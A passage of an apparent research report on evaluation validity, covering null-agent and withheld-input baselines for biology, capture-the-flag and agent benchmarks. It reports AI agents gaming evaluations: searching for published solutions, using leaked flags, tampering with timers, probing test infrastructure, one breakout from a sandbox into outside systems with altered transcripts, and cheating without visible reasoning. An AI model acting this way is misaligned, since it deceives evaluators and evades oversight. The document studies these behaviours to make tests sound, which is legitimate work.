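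A partial-input share cannot be calculated from these results, because *CoRefine* does not report a score for the same models with the data. It reports scores of roughly 23–48% for the agents in the original BixBench study, but those were different models using a different procedure. According to the benchmark comparison in *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), the original study also had a limited no-data control.

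In that original multiple-choice procedure, a second model, rather than the agent, chooses the option after reading the agent's notebook and written answer, as *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) explains. The second model could therefore pick a correct option that the agent's work does not support. A tester could measure this by giving the second model an empty notebook and a blank answer and counting how often it still picks the correct option.

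The open-answer questions avoid that problem, and current agents do well on them. The structural biology agent *Speak to a Protein* scored 78.5% on a subset called BixBench-Verified-50, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% (*Speak to a Protein*, 2025). Rerunning both agents on the same questions with empty data folders would give an up-to-date measure of how much of their scores they can reach without the data.

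### What two similar tests found

Two other benchmarks of biological data analysis do have scores with and without the data. Neither tests dangerous capabilities specifically, but both contain tasks much like BixBench's.

*BioStudyBench* has 25 tasks based on biomedical studies published between July and September 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of all eight models tested. An agent has to find public data and reproduce the study's main finding. The models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks without data or tools, and between 56% and 95% with them. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest without data or tools, rose from 50.7% to 94.7%.

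The models probably predicted many of these findings rather than recalling them from memory. In a larger test, Li, Karim and Gensbigler gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 recent papers. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it correctly predicted the direction and significance of 83% of those where the study had found an effect. Researchers tend to study effects they have reason to expect, and a model trained on the literature can often guess them. *BioStudyBench* had used GPT-6 Sol to screen out predictable findings, but other models could still predict some of the rest.

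Zhang and Li changed the data as well as removing it. They used 18 questions from BAISBench, a test of single-cell biology, which studies the gene activity of individual cells. Claude agents got 95% right with the data and 83% without it. If chance were 25%, the partial-input share would also be 83%, but that alone would not show that the data hardly mattered.

To test whether correct answers were grounded in the data, the researchers made two altered versions of the data for each question. One removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the other changed the evidence to support a different option. They counted a correct answer as grounded only if the agent changed its answer or objected when the evidence was removed, and switched to the new option when the evidence supported it. By this standard, 41% of the answers were both correct and grounded.

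So the 12-point gap between 95% and 83% understates how much the data mattered, but fewer than half the answers passed the stricter test. In one run, the question asked which gene marks the cells that line blood vessels, and the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave the answer full credit.

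The agents seem to have sometimes relied on prior knowledge over the data. On ten questions about genes, they followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs, and in 93% when the researchers hid the gene names. The sample is small and selective. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions met the researchers' standard for being decidable from the data, and they dropped four of those because the data did not support the official answer. But the same method, which is analogous to Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises, could be applied to BixBench.

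### ABC-Bench without the DNA sequence

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) presents three practical tasks for AI agents. SecureBio designed the tasks to follow steps on a possible path to acquiring hazardous DNA. In Fragment Design, the agent divides a DNA sequence into shorter pieces that a laboratory could order and reassemble. In Screening Evasion, it tries to disguise a sequence from the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In the third task, it writes a program for a liquid-handling robot.

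Liu and colleagues report no run with part of the input withheld and no null agent. The closest they come is reducing the hints about method in the prompts. The human experts used an earlier version with more hints, and the researchers found that later models did better with fewer. Removing these hints doesn't create a partial-input baseline, because an expert should be able to manage without them.

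A baseline for Fragment Design would withhold the file containing the target sequence. An agent cannot divide a sequence it has never seen, so a sound test should give it a score of zero. Whether ABC-Bench would depends on the scoring. Liu and colleagues award partial credit for each requirement that an answer meets. Reflection, which used the same task, lists four automatic checks: the length of the fragments, their number, the make-up of their overlapping ends, and whether they rebuild the target exactly.

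Only the last check necessarily requires the target. An agent that invented a DNA sequence and divided it neatly might pass the other three. If all four checks carried equal weight, that agent could score 75% for a useless answer, while the human experts in Liu and colleagues' study averaged 33%. Reflection gives credit only when an answer passes all four checks, so the same agent would score zero.

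For the robot task, the tester could withhold the description of which DNA and reagents each well contains and at what concentrations. The agent could still write a program that runs and heats the mixture correctly, because those steps follow from the standard procedure, but it should lose the credit for volumes and transfers. The credit it still earns is the baseline for interpreting the other scores, including the perfect scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

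## Capture-the-flag tasks solved without the intended attack

The cyber questions in WMDP can leak their answers through the multiple-choice options. A capture-the-flag task has no options and is designed so that the agent can get the flag only by carrying out an attack. In practice, agents get flags in several other ways, and they usually receive the same score whichever way they used.

### How the tasks work

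*Cybench* (2024) is a widely used set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. In one example, the agent gets a Linux terminal and two files: a short program and its output. The program probably encrypted the flag, so the agent has to work out how to reverse the encryption. In other tasks, the flag is on a separate machine that the agent must break into.

Developers use capture-the-flag results to judge dangerous capabilities. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models on more than 100 public challenges. OpenAI excluded one comparison model from the college-level results because that model had trained on those challenges.

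Guessing is nearly hopeless if the flag is random. A string of 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has

16¹⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

possible values. Many competition flags are easier than this because they are phrases related to the challenge, with some letters swapped for digits. Even so, CAISI found that models often tried to guess Cybench flags from words in the task and never succeeded.

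The chance of guessing a flag is effectively zero, so the partial-input share is the score without the target machine or files divided by the score with them. An agent that produces the flag when the target is missing has probably remembered the flag or found a leak.

### Asking for the flag without the files

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, ran this test on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the agent must work out what a compiled program does. Twenty-seven came from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students, and 61 came from NYU CTF Bench, a harder collection from 2017 to 2023. They gave each model only the written description of a challenge, without the program or any tools, and asked for the flag.

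Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags (7.4%) exactly. With the program and tools, it solved 92.6%, so its partial-input share was 7.4/92.6, or about 8%. No model produced a complete flag from NYU CTF Bench.

The researchers also counted partial matches, where the model's answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each had partial matches on 25.9% of the picoCTF challenges. But four characters can be a single word that a model guessed from the description, so a partial match is much weaker evidence that the model remembered the flag.

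Although remembered flags evidently explain few of the picoCTF solves, many more could come from remembering how to solve the challenge. Most old challenges have public walkthroughs, and a model may recall the steps of one without recalling the flag. It can then get the flag by repeating those steps on the program, but it scores zero when the program is withheld because it has nothing to apply them to.

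Benkraouda and colleagues looked for subtler effects of familiarity by rerunning the challenges that each model had solved, this time with new names or reworded descriptions. On picoCTF, solve rates fell by at most five points. On NYU CTF Bench, the drops ranged from 7.7 points (Opus 4.7) to 30 points (GPT-5, after renaming). The researchers interpreted these drops as a sign that the models relied on surface cues.

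This is doubtful, because they reran only challenges that the model had already solved and did not report rerunning the unchanged versions. The model would also have failed some of those the second time, especially the hard ones. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran the same Cybench tasks under different instructions and found that the result flipped between pass and fail 18.9% of the time even when no cheating had occurred. Much of the fall on NYU CTF Bench could be ordinary variation of this kind.

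### Flags left in the environment

Withholding the target also removes any flag left in it by mistake. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. In a run without the environment, the agent would not have that file, so it would score zero and the task would look sound.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which remedies fail to fix it. Four of its five types reach the model through training. In the fifth, the agent gets the answer during the run, from the test environment, from the internet or by breaking out of its sandbox. This depends on what the agent does in each run, so benchmark makers cannot rule it out in advance.

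A different ablation could catch many of these leaks. The tester would repair the vulnerability that the agent is supposed to exploit and leave the rest of the environment unchanged. In a puzzle made of files, the tester would replace the encrypted flag with random data. Even a skilled attacker should then fail, so any success must come from another route. ImpossibleBench uses a similar idea in a set of coding tasks altered so that any pass implies a shortcut.

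Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) once ran something like this by mistake, when it misconfigured a cyber test so that nobody could solve it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. Anyone who repairs a target on purpose therefore needs good isolation. The result would also need careful interpretation, since an agent may take a shortcut only when the intended attack doesn't work.

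### Reused challenges and live competitions

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five live competitions in 2025, where the challenges were new and the agents could not rely on remembered walkthroughs. They compared the agents' results with their results on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. They used three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each in two agent frameworks, with up to three tries per challenge.

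On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the reused challenges and 6.3% of the live ones. All six combinations of model and framework did better on the reused set, most by more than a factor of two.

The live challenges may have been harder. Ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks these competitions, suggest the two sets were broadly comparable, but the ratings are crude and apply to whole events. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate difficulty from contamination. All three models are also old, and stronger ones could show a larger or smaller gap.

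Next, Lee and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt telling the agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely only on its own reasoning. They tested two of the models this way on all 180 reused challenges. Of the 360 pairs of model and challenge, the number solved fell from 49 to 35. They conclude that a significant portion of the original success probably came from contamination.

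An instruction is a much weaker test than withholding input, because a model can ignore an instruction or take it too far, and it can do neither when the tester removes the program. The model may be unable to set aside what it remembers, and the tester cannot check whether it did. Angulo and colleagues reject such controls because they think an evaluation's integrity cannot depend on the compliance of the system under test. "Any pre-trained knowledge" also includes knowing how encryption works, so a model that followed the instruction literally could fail a challenge it had never seen. And a fall of 14 solves is small enough that luck may account for part of it.

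Instructions that forbid particular actions are easier to check, because the actions appear in the transcript. Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models web access and 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. When no rule forbade cheating, models cheated in 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%), mostly by searching for published solutions. An instruction not to cheat cut this share to 14.7%, and a sterner one that threatened automatic failure cut it to 5.9%.

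Honest solves became more common under both instructions, whereas in CTFusion the instruction lowered the score. The difference makes sense if the rule against searching left the models free to use everything they knew. But under the sternest wording, eight models still got at least one pass by cheating, and seven that had never probed the test's infrastructure started probing it.

### Tracing each flag to its source

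*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how an agent found each flag. Its system, CTF-ABACUS, puts all the agent's actions in order and looks for the first genuine attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag.

The system records a genuine solve if the flag appears in the target's output after an attack, and an "undemonstrated exploit" if it appears there with no prior attack. Flags from outside sources count as looked up. When a flag first appears in the model's own reasoning, a person reads the case and decides where the flag came from.

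Milner and colleagues applied this to 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. Language models did most of the judging. Security researchers then rejudged 92 cases without seeing the earlier verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that an exploit was undemonstrated.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The first and fifth counts in this table are calculated from the study's other figures, and the last column is an inference about what a withholding test would find.

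| Where the flag came from | Flags | Would it still turn up without the target? |
|---|---|---|
| The target, after a demonstrated attack | 770 (72.9%) | No |
| The target, with no demonstrated attack | 151 (14.3%) | No |
| Derived in the model's reasoning | 115 (10.9%) | Not if the derivation needs the files |
| Recalled from training | 9 (0.9%) | Yes |
| Looked up elsewhere | 8 (0.8%) | Yes, with internet access |
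| Leaked in the run's context, guessed or unclear | 3 (0.3%) | Possibly |

A withholding test could therefore detect the source of about 17 flags, or 20 at most, and would miss the 151 that agents got from the target with no visible attack. Memory may have helped with more than the nine recalled flags, because an agent that follows a remembered walkthrough still carries out the attack, and CTF-ABACUS would record a genuine solve.

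In two of the runs the agent could not reach the target, which made them accidental withholding tests. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it was meant to run, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 found the organisers' published solution online. Both runs counted as solved under the ordinary scoring.

The share of flags backed by a demonstrated attack ranged from 62% to 87% across benchmarks. It was lowest on Cybench, where agents also recovered the fewest flags, so a benchmark's difficulty does not guarantee its validity.

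When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for demonstrated attacks, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, apparently meaning percentage points. With 47 runs that could not be judged excluded, the overall score fell from 1,056/1,388 (about 76%) to 770/1,388 (about 55%). The correction was similar for all six models, but it still changed their order because some scores had been close. It varied widely between benchmarks, from 11.4 on CTFTiny to 29.8 on InterCode-CTF, which consists of picoCTF tasks.

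### What an undemonstrated exploit shows

An exploit is undemonstrated when the transcript contains no convincing attack before the flag appears. Such a run is poor evidence that the agent can carry out the exploit, which is reason enough not to count it as a demonstration.

An agent that finds a flag without the intended attack has not necessarily broken a rule. In a beginner's challenge, the author may have meant the flag to be found in plain sight. Milner and colleagues had no official solutions to compare the runs with, and they accept that on trivial challenges even a human reviewer cannot always tell an exploit from a shortcut. The same command may be part of a careful analysis in one run and happen to display the flag in another. They tried a simple detector that searched for keywords in the command that produced the flag. It triggered on 28.2% of the recoveries backed by an attack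 and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it did not distinguish the two.

An agent that cheats may still be able to carry out the intended attack. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of Kouremetis and colleagues' 23 tasks, only eight of them cleanly. Under a plain instruction against cheating, it passed 20, all cleanly. Each figure comes from a single run per task, and the model may have relied partly on memory for some of the clean passes. Still, a tester who subtracted the cheated passes would have credited the model with eight tasks when it could do about 20, and underestimating a model is the more dangerous error in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

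Other evidence also suggests that the strongest models can carry out real attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models broke into a simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not planted any route in, so the models had to find their own.

For the 115 derived flags, a person judged that the model had worked out the answer in its reasoning without running an attack. This is a valid solution when the challenge is to undo an encoding. Milner and colleagues' strict score gives no credit for it, which makes the models look somewhat worse than the evidence warrants. Counting derived flags as supported raises the supported share from 72.9% to 83.8%.

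Deleting every challenge that ever leaked its flag would also remove many that other agents solved properly, because whether a flag is exposed depends partly on where an agent looks. Some models demonstrated an attack and others did not on 40.3% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models.

### Why reported cheating rates differ

The American and British institutes have both published rates of cheating in cyber tests. Hamin and Edelman report that models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench runs and 4.8% of its runs on an internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives AISI's July 2026 figures, which range from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

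These look contradictory until one checks what each study counted:

| Study | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Successes from solutions found online | All runs | 0.3% |
| CAISI, internal CVE-Bench | Successes from fooling the grader | All runs | 4.8% |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat, successful or not | All runs | 7.8–14.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule stated | Passes that involved cheating | Passes only | 37.1% |
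| Milner and colleagues | Flags without a demonstrated attack | Recovered flags only | 27.1% |

CAISI's Cybench figure is low partly because it counts only successes but divides them by all runs, including failures. It comes from four cases, three from GPT-5 and one from o3, in logs that also covered weaker models. CAISI calls both of its figures lower bounds.

The CVE-Bench grader checks for an effect on the target server, such as a crash, and some models caused the effect by cruder means than exploiting the intended vulnerability. A test that withholds the server would miss this, because there would be nothing to crash. Repairing the vulnerability and running the task again would expose it, since the cruder methods would still work.

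AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks a stated rule, even if it achieves nothing. The closest figure from Kouremetis and colleagues is therefore their rate of attempts, which was 33.0% of tasks with no rule, 18.6% with the plain instruction and 8.5% with the stern one. AISI's tests state rules, and its rates are around the lower two figures. These rates are little evidence of whether scores are inflated. AISI reviews by hand the transcripts behind its published capability results, and knows of no success among them that came from cheating.

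Milner and colleagues' figure counts derived flags as well as flags that were in plain view, so it is hardly a cheating rate. An agent's attempt to cheat may thus leave its score unchanged, and an agent can gain unearned points without trying to cheat. NIST's *Background*, a companion to CAISI's findings, explains that for measurement, it matters whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or intended.

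### Transcript review compared with withholding

Reading transcripts can reveal looked-up solutions and exposed flags, which make up most of the known problem. It is least effective at detecting recalled solutions, because a model can remember one without writing anything about it. Even when a model plainly cheats, its reasoning may not mention it. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably help either.

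Evaluators can interpret a withholding test without judging what the agent was doing. If the agent returns the flag when the target is withheld, something is wrong with the evaluation, and anyone can repeat the run. The test also takes little compute, because a run with nothing to attack should be short.

*MobileCybench* (2026) tests agents on finding vulnerabilities in mobile apps. In one setting, it withholds the app's source code, which many real attackers would not have. This is not a partial-input baseline, since a skilled attacker could still succeed without the code, but it raises the same worry that an agent might get the missing material elsewhere. An audit of the available transcripts found no successful run in that setting in which the agent had looked up the public source code. The paper still does not claim that the setting is free of contamination, because the models could have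 seen the code in training.

Transcripts are also only as trustworthy as the system that records them. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cyber test broke out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems. Investigators found that the transcripts had been altered. Evaluators testing hacking ability therefore need some record that the agent cannot access.

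Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, suggest planting canaries, hidden random strings in places where an honest solver has no reason to look. If one appears in the agent's output, the agent has accessed a place it shouldn't have, and the tester can discard the score without interpreting the rest of the run. Canaries cannot detect a remembered flag, but the tester can check for one by replacing the published flag with a new random one before each run, wherever the task allows it. An agent that then submits the old flag must have got it from memory or from a published copy.

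## Autonomy and software tasks passed by agents that do nothing or see too little

To pass a capture-the-flag task, an agent must at least submit a secret string. Many tests of autonomous work have no such string, so the grader checks the files or records the agent leaves behind. Sometimes these are acceptable before the agent starts. An agent may also pass because it remembers the task or can guess the answer without looking at the material. Researchers first measured this kind of guessing in 2018, the year of the SNLI studies, with agents that moved around simulated houses.

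### Questions about a house the agent never sees

In embodied question answering, an agent starts in a simulated house and gets a question such as "What color is the car?" It has to find the car using only the view from its own camera, then answer. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) trained simple models on the questions and answers alone and compared them with published agents that could see and move. One model looked up the most similar training question and gave that question's most common answer. Another averaged numerical representations of the words in the question and fed the result to a classifier.

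The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly, by how many moves from the object the agent started. PACMAN and NMC are the two published agents, each in its stronger version.

| Method | 10 moves | 30 moves | 50 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 17.15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |
| Most similar training question | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |
| Averaged question words | 50.34% | 50.34% | 50.34% |
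| PACMAN, with vision | 50.21% | 42.26% | 40.76% |
| NMC, with vision | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |

Only NMC beat the word-averaging model, and only when it started about a metre from the object. The word-averaging model could do this well because all but six of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set, and many had one especially common answer, such as grey for the colour of a bathtub, which was right half the time.

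Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, extended the check to three tasks and blanked out either the camera images or the language. In one task, the agent follows written directions through photographs of real homes. In homes it had not trained on, the complete model reached the destination 19.6% of the time, and a version without vision reached it 22.1% of the time. A model given only its last move and the currently possible moves reached it 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the simple random walk published with the task. That model had learned habits such as not turning left straight after turning right.

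These results depended on the training method. When the models learned from their own moves instead of always following the correct route, the full model scored 21.8% and the version without vision scored 13.9%.

Thomason and colleagues tested the complete model with ideal camera views on a revised set of the house questions, and it scored 64.0%. A model that saw only the questions scored 48.8%, and always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%. With 19.8% in place of chance, the partial-input share is (48.8 − 19.8) / (64.0 − 19.8), or about 66%.

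Their third task had no such leak. Its makers had arranged the objects in each room at random, so the same question had different answers in different rooms. The question-only model scored 41.7%, the same as always giving the most common answer, while the complete model scored 88.3%. Thomason and colleagues asked that all future work on tasks with several kinds of input report a model's score with only one of them.

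*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) proposed scoring navigation as well as answers. Starting 50 moves away, its agent ended up 2.36 metres closer to the object on average, while the blind baseline ended up 0.44 metres further away. The navigation score reveals when an agent never looks for the object. But an agent could walk up to the bathtub and still give "grey" as its default answer, so a good navigation score does not show that the agent based its answer on what it saw.

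### Passing by doing nothing

τ-bench is a test of customer service, not of a dangerous capability, but it shows clearly how an agent can earn credit for nothing. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's written policy and uses tools to look up and change records. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, grade it by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the database that a correct agent would have left.

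Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves it unchanged, and so passes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a null agent, which returns only empty responses, passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6.0% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks, so it must have failed some that the null agent passed, presumably by making changes it should have refused to make. The impossible tasks do test something, then, because a working agent can fail them. But the score doesn't show whether an agent read the policy and refused or did nothing.

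Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) later found, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, that an agent that does nothing passes five of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. In those five, a correct agent makes no change to the database and the grader requires no particular information in the reply. The earlier figure of 6.0% would be about seven tasks, and the difference may come from different versions of the tasks or slightly different criteria. By either count, doing nothing passes a far smaller share of retail tasks than of airline tasks.

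The grader otherwise checks results fairly well. When Zhang and colleagues replayed a successful conversation, it scored 1, and when they corrupted one of the agent's changes to the database, it scored 0. A null agent can still get credit from a grader that checks results properly, because the correct final state is sometimes the same as the initial state.

*WorkBench* (2024), a test of office tasks such as scheduling meetings, has the same feature but reports it openly. Of its 690 tasks, 122 require no action, for example because the condition for scheduling a meeting is not met. An agent that did nothing should therefore score about 17.7%. One of the agents tested scored 16% overall, with 77% on the no-action tasks and 2% on the rest. The best agent scored 43% overall, with 75% on the no-action tasks and 36% on the rest. Reporting the two groups separately shows that the weaker agent could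 complete almost none of the tasks that required action.

Another remedy is to pair each impossible task with a feasible one. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) does this with retail tasks from a successor to τ-bench. Each of its 96 blocked tasks has a feasible counterpart with the original request and different identification numbers. If agents had to pass both tasks in a pair to get credit, an agent that always did nothing would score zero, and so would one that always complied. Deleting the impossible tasks would also give the do-nothing agent a score of zero, but the test would no longer measure whether an agent knows when to refuse.

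Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on such problems. Evaluators can use it to check whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the tested capability, whether a positive grade means the agent succeeded, and whether the benchmark's makers report its limitations. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had faults on the first point, seven had faults on the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, the test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, and removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

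A null agent that submits nothing can miss credit that a grader would give to an empty but well-formed submission. ComtradeBench asks agents to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Zhang and colleagues found that a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100 on it, while Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5. The software around the models handled the difficult parts, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. The grader checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report of its work. On one task, an empty data file with a well-formed report scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records.

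When the researchers made the models do all the work and compared the models' records with the true ones, average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974. A tester should therefore run several versions of the null agent, including one that submits an empty file in the right format and one that submits invented data.

### Naming the faulty file without the code

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the project's code, and has to fix the problem. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the project's name and the text of the report, and asked for the path of a file that needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched one of the files in the real fix.

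The best score was 76%. The projects contain about 764 Python files on average, so a blind guess would almost never be right. Because some reports mention a file path, Liang and colleagues also calculated accuracy on reports without paths or import statements.

A model could name the right file for several reasons. It may remember this particular fix. It may know the project well enough to guess where a feature lives, as an experienced contributor would. Or the report may use words that also appear in the file's name. To separate these, Liang and colleagues put together several other sets of tasks:

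- 200 tasks from the larger original SWE-bench that are not in the Verified set
- 217 mostly newer reports from the same projects
- 245 reports from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy and PyTorch
- 75 tasks from C# projects, and 39 tasks that ask for code to be reorganised.

On projects outside SWE-bench, the best score was 53%. Because models have probably seen those projects in training too, Liang and colleagues take the 23-point gap as a sign that models have memorised SWE-bench material in particular. This is reasonable, but the seven outside projects may also have less predictable file names or be harder to navigate. Even 53% is a high score for a model that can't see the code. Much of the apparent leak in SWE-bench is probably general familiarity with famous projects, which would help a model in real work only on those projects.

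Naming a file is also much easier than repairing it. The full-input score is for repair, so the 76% cannot go into the formula for the partial-input share. The 76% does show that models could often skip the search for the fault, which is part of what SWE-bench is supposed to test.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether models remembered the repairs themselves. They showed models a task's identifier and a few pieces of the problem report, then revealed more in stages. People checked the answers for details that had not yet appeared. Every model gave such details for more than 65% of the tasks and reproduced part of the actual repair or its tests for more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it might have inferred from its knowledge of the project.

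Next, they disguised the projects by rewording the reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the parts near the fault, without changing what the programs did. Four models' success rates then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop. On tasks newer than the models, the same disguise did not lower the success rate, although the agents needed more steps. This control suggests that the disguise had not simply made the tasks harder.

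The drop is much smaller than 65%, so the models could evidently solve many of the partly remembered tasks without relying on memory. But the drop may understate the effect of memory, since a model might recognise a familiar fault under new names. Even so, it is better evidence about the ordinary score than the result of a run without the code, because the agent still has everything it needs to do the task honestly.

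### RE-Bench's zero and METR's time horizons

RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR published in 2024, has a null agent built into its scoring. Each task comes with a working but poor starting solution, which the agent tries to improve. METR also has a strong reference solution, and puts the agent's result on a scale between the two:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

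An agent that returns the starting solution unchanged scores 0, and one that matches the reference solution scores 1. If a program takes ten seconds at the start and the reference version takes two, an agent that gets it down to six seconds scores (6 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 0.5. Without this scale, the agent might get credit for code that METR wrote.

The scale doesn't correct for faked improvements. If the agent tampers with the timer so that the program appears to take 0.1 seconds, it scores about 1.24, better than the reference. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 30.4% of its RE-Bench runs, compared with 0.7% on HCAST, METR's broader set of mostly software tasks, possibly because agents can see the scoring function in RE-Bench. Running a null agent would not have revealed a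 problem with either benchmark.

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would take. METR fits a curve to an agent's passes and failures on tasks of many lengths. If h is the horizon and t is the human time for a task, the curve gives the chance of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

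The estimate can be quite sensitive to how evaluators count cheating. In an invented example with β = 1, an agent passes half of all eight-hour tasks, so its horizon is eight hours. The evaluators then decide to count its cheated runs as failures, and its success rate on eight-hour tasks falls to 40%. If β stays the same, the new horizon is

8 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 5.3 hours

A ten-point change in the success rate has cut the horizon by a third. If success fell more slowly with length (a smaller β), the same change would cut the horizon by more.

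Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing would have a similar effect. Suppose that doing nothing passes one task in six at every length, and that the agent passes all of those as well as 40% of the other eight-hour tasks. Its overall success rate on eight-hour tasks is 1/6 + 5/6 × 0.4, or 50%, so its horizon again looks like eight hours. These passes distort the results most among the longest tasks, which agents rarely pass by doing the work. Running a null agent on every task would identify them with almost no compute, since the agent does nothing.

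Counting cheated runs as passes credits the agent with work it did not do, but counting them as failures assumes it could not have done the work honestly, which was often untrue of Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench. Evaluators could publish the horizon under both rules and rerun the affected tasks with the shortcut removed to see which result is more accurate.

### What to remove from a long task

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the test cannot be passed without that capability. A partial-input baseline checks this by removing something an agent needs to pass honestly and seeing whether it still passes. This reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut still works after the removal. For example, an agent with no terminal and no other way to submit will score zero even if it remembers the whole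 solution.

| What the tester removes | Could an honest expert still succeed? | Could a shortcut still work? | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or data, leaving a way to submit | No | Yes | Any credit needs explaining |
| Every tool, including the way to submit | No | No | Nothing, because the score must be zero |
| Scores and test results during the work | Usually, but more slowly | Sometimes | A drop has several possible causes |
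| Web access | Often | Yes, from memory or local files | A drop has several possible causes |
| A reference solution left within reach | Yes | Not by that route | A drop shows how much the leak helped |

For a software task, the tester could withhold the project's files and ask for the repair as text. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models would sometimes get part of the repair right. But if the repair has to fit the existing code exactly, a model that remembers the code slightly wrong will score zero. Asking for something smaller, as Liang and colleagues did with the file's path, makes the baseline more sensitive but less closely related to the final score.

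The effect of removing feedback is harder to interpret, because an agent that cannot run the tests loses both a legitimate way to find its mistakes and the chance to tailor its work to the grader. Testers can separate these effects by leaving the visible tests in place and grading the final work on hidden ones. SpecBench, a coding benchmark from Shao and colleagues, uses the gap between results on visible and hidden tests in this way.

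Web access raises the same difficulty, because an engineer might use it to read documentation or to find a published fix. It is better to block only the fix. Audits of existing agent benchmarks have found many gradeable loopholes. In Luo and colleagues' audit, they were concentrated in a few places, especially reference solutions that agents could reach through a project's version history. Someone repairing the fault honestly does not need the later commits, so removing them should not make the task harder.

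Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut as

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

In their paired comparisons, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The comparisons covered only cases where the auditors had found a shortcut and had a score to compare with, so the range is weak evidence of how inflated an ordinary benchmark score is. Measuring G is also the reverse of running a partial-input baseline. It blocks the shortcut but leaves the intended solution available, which gives a direct estimate of what the agent can do without the shortcut.

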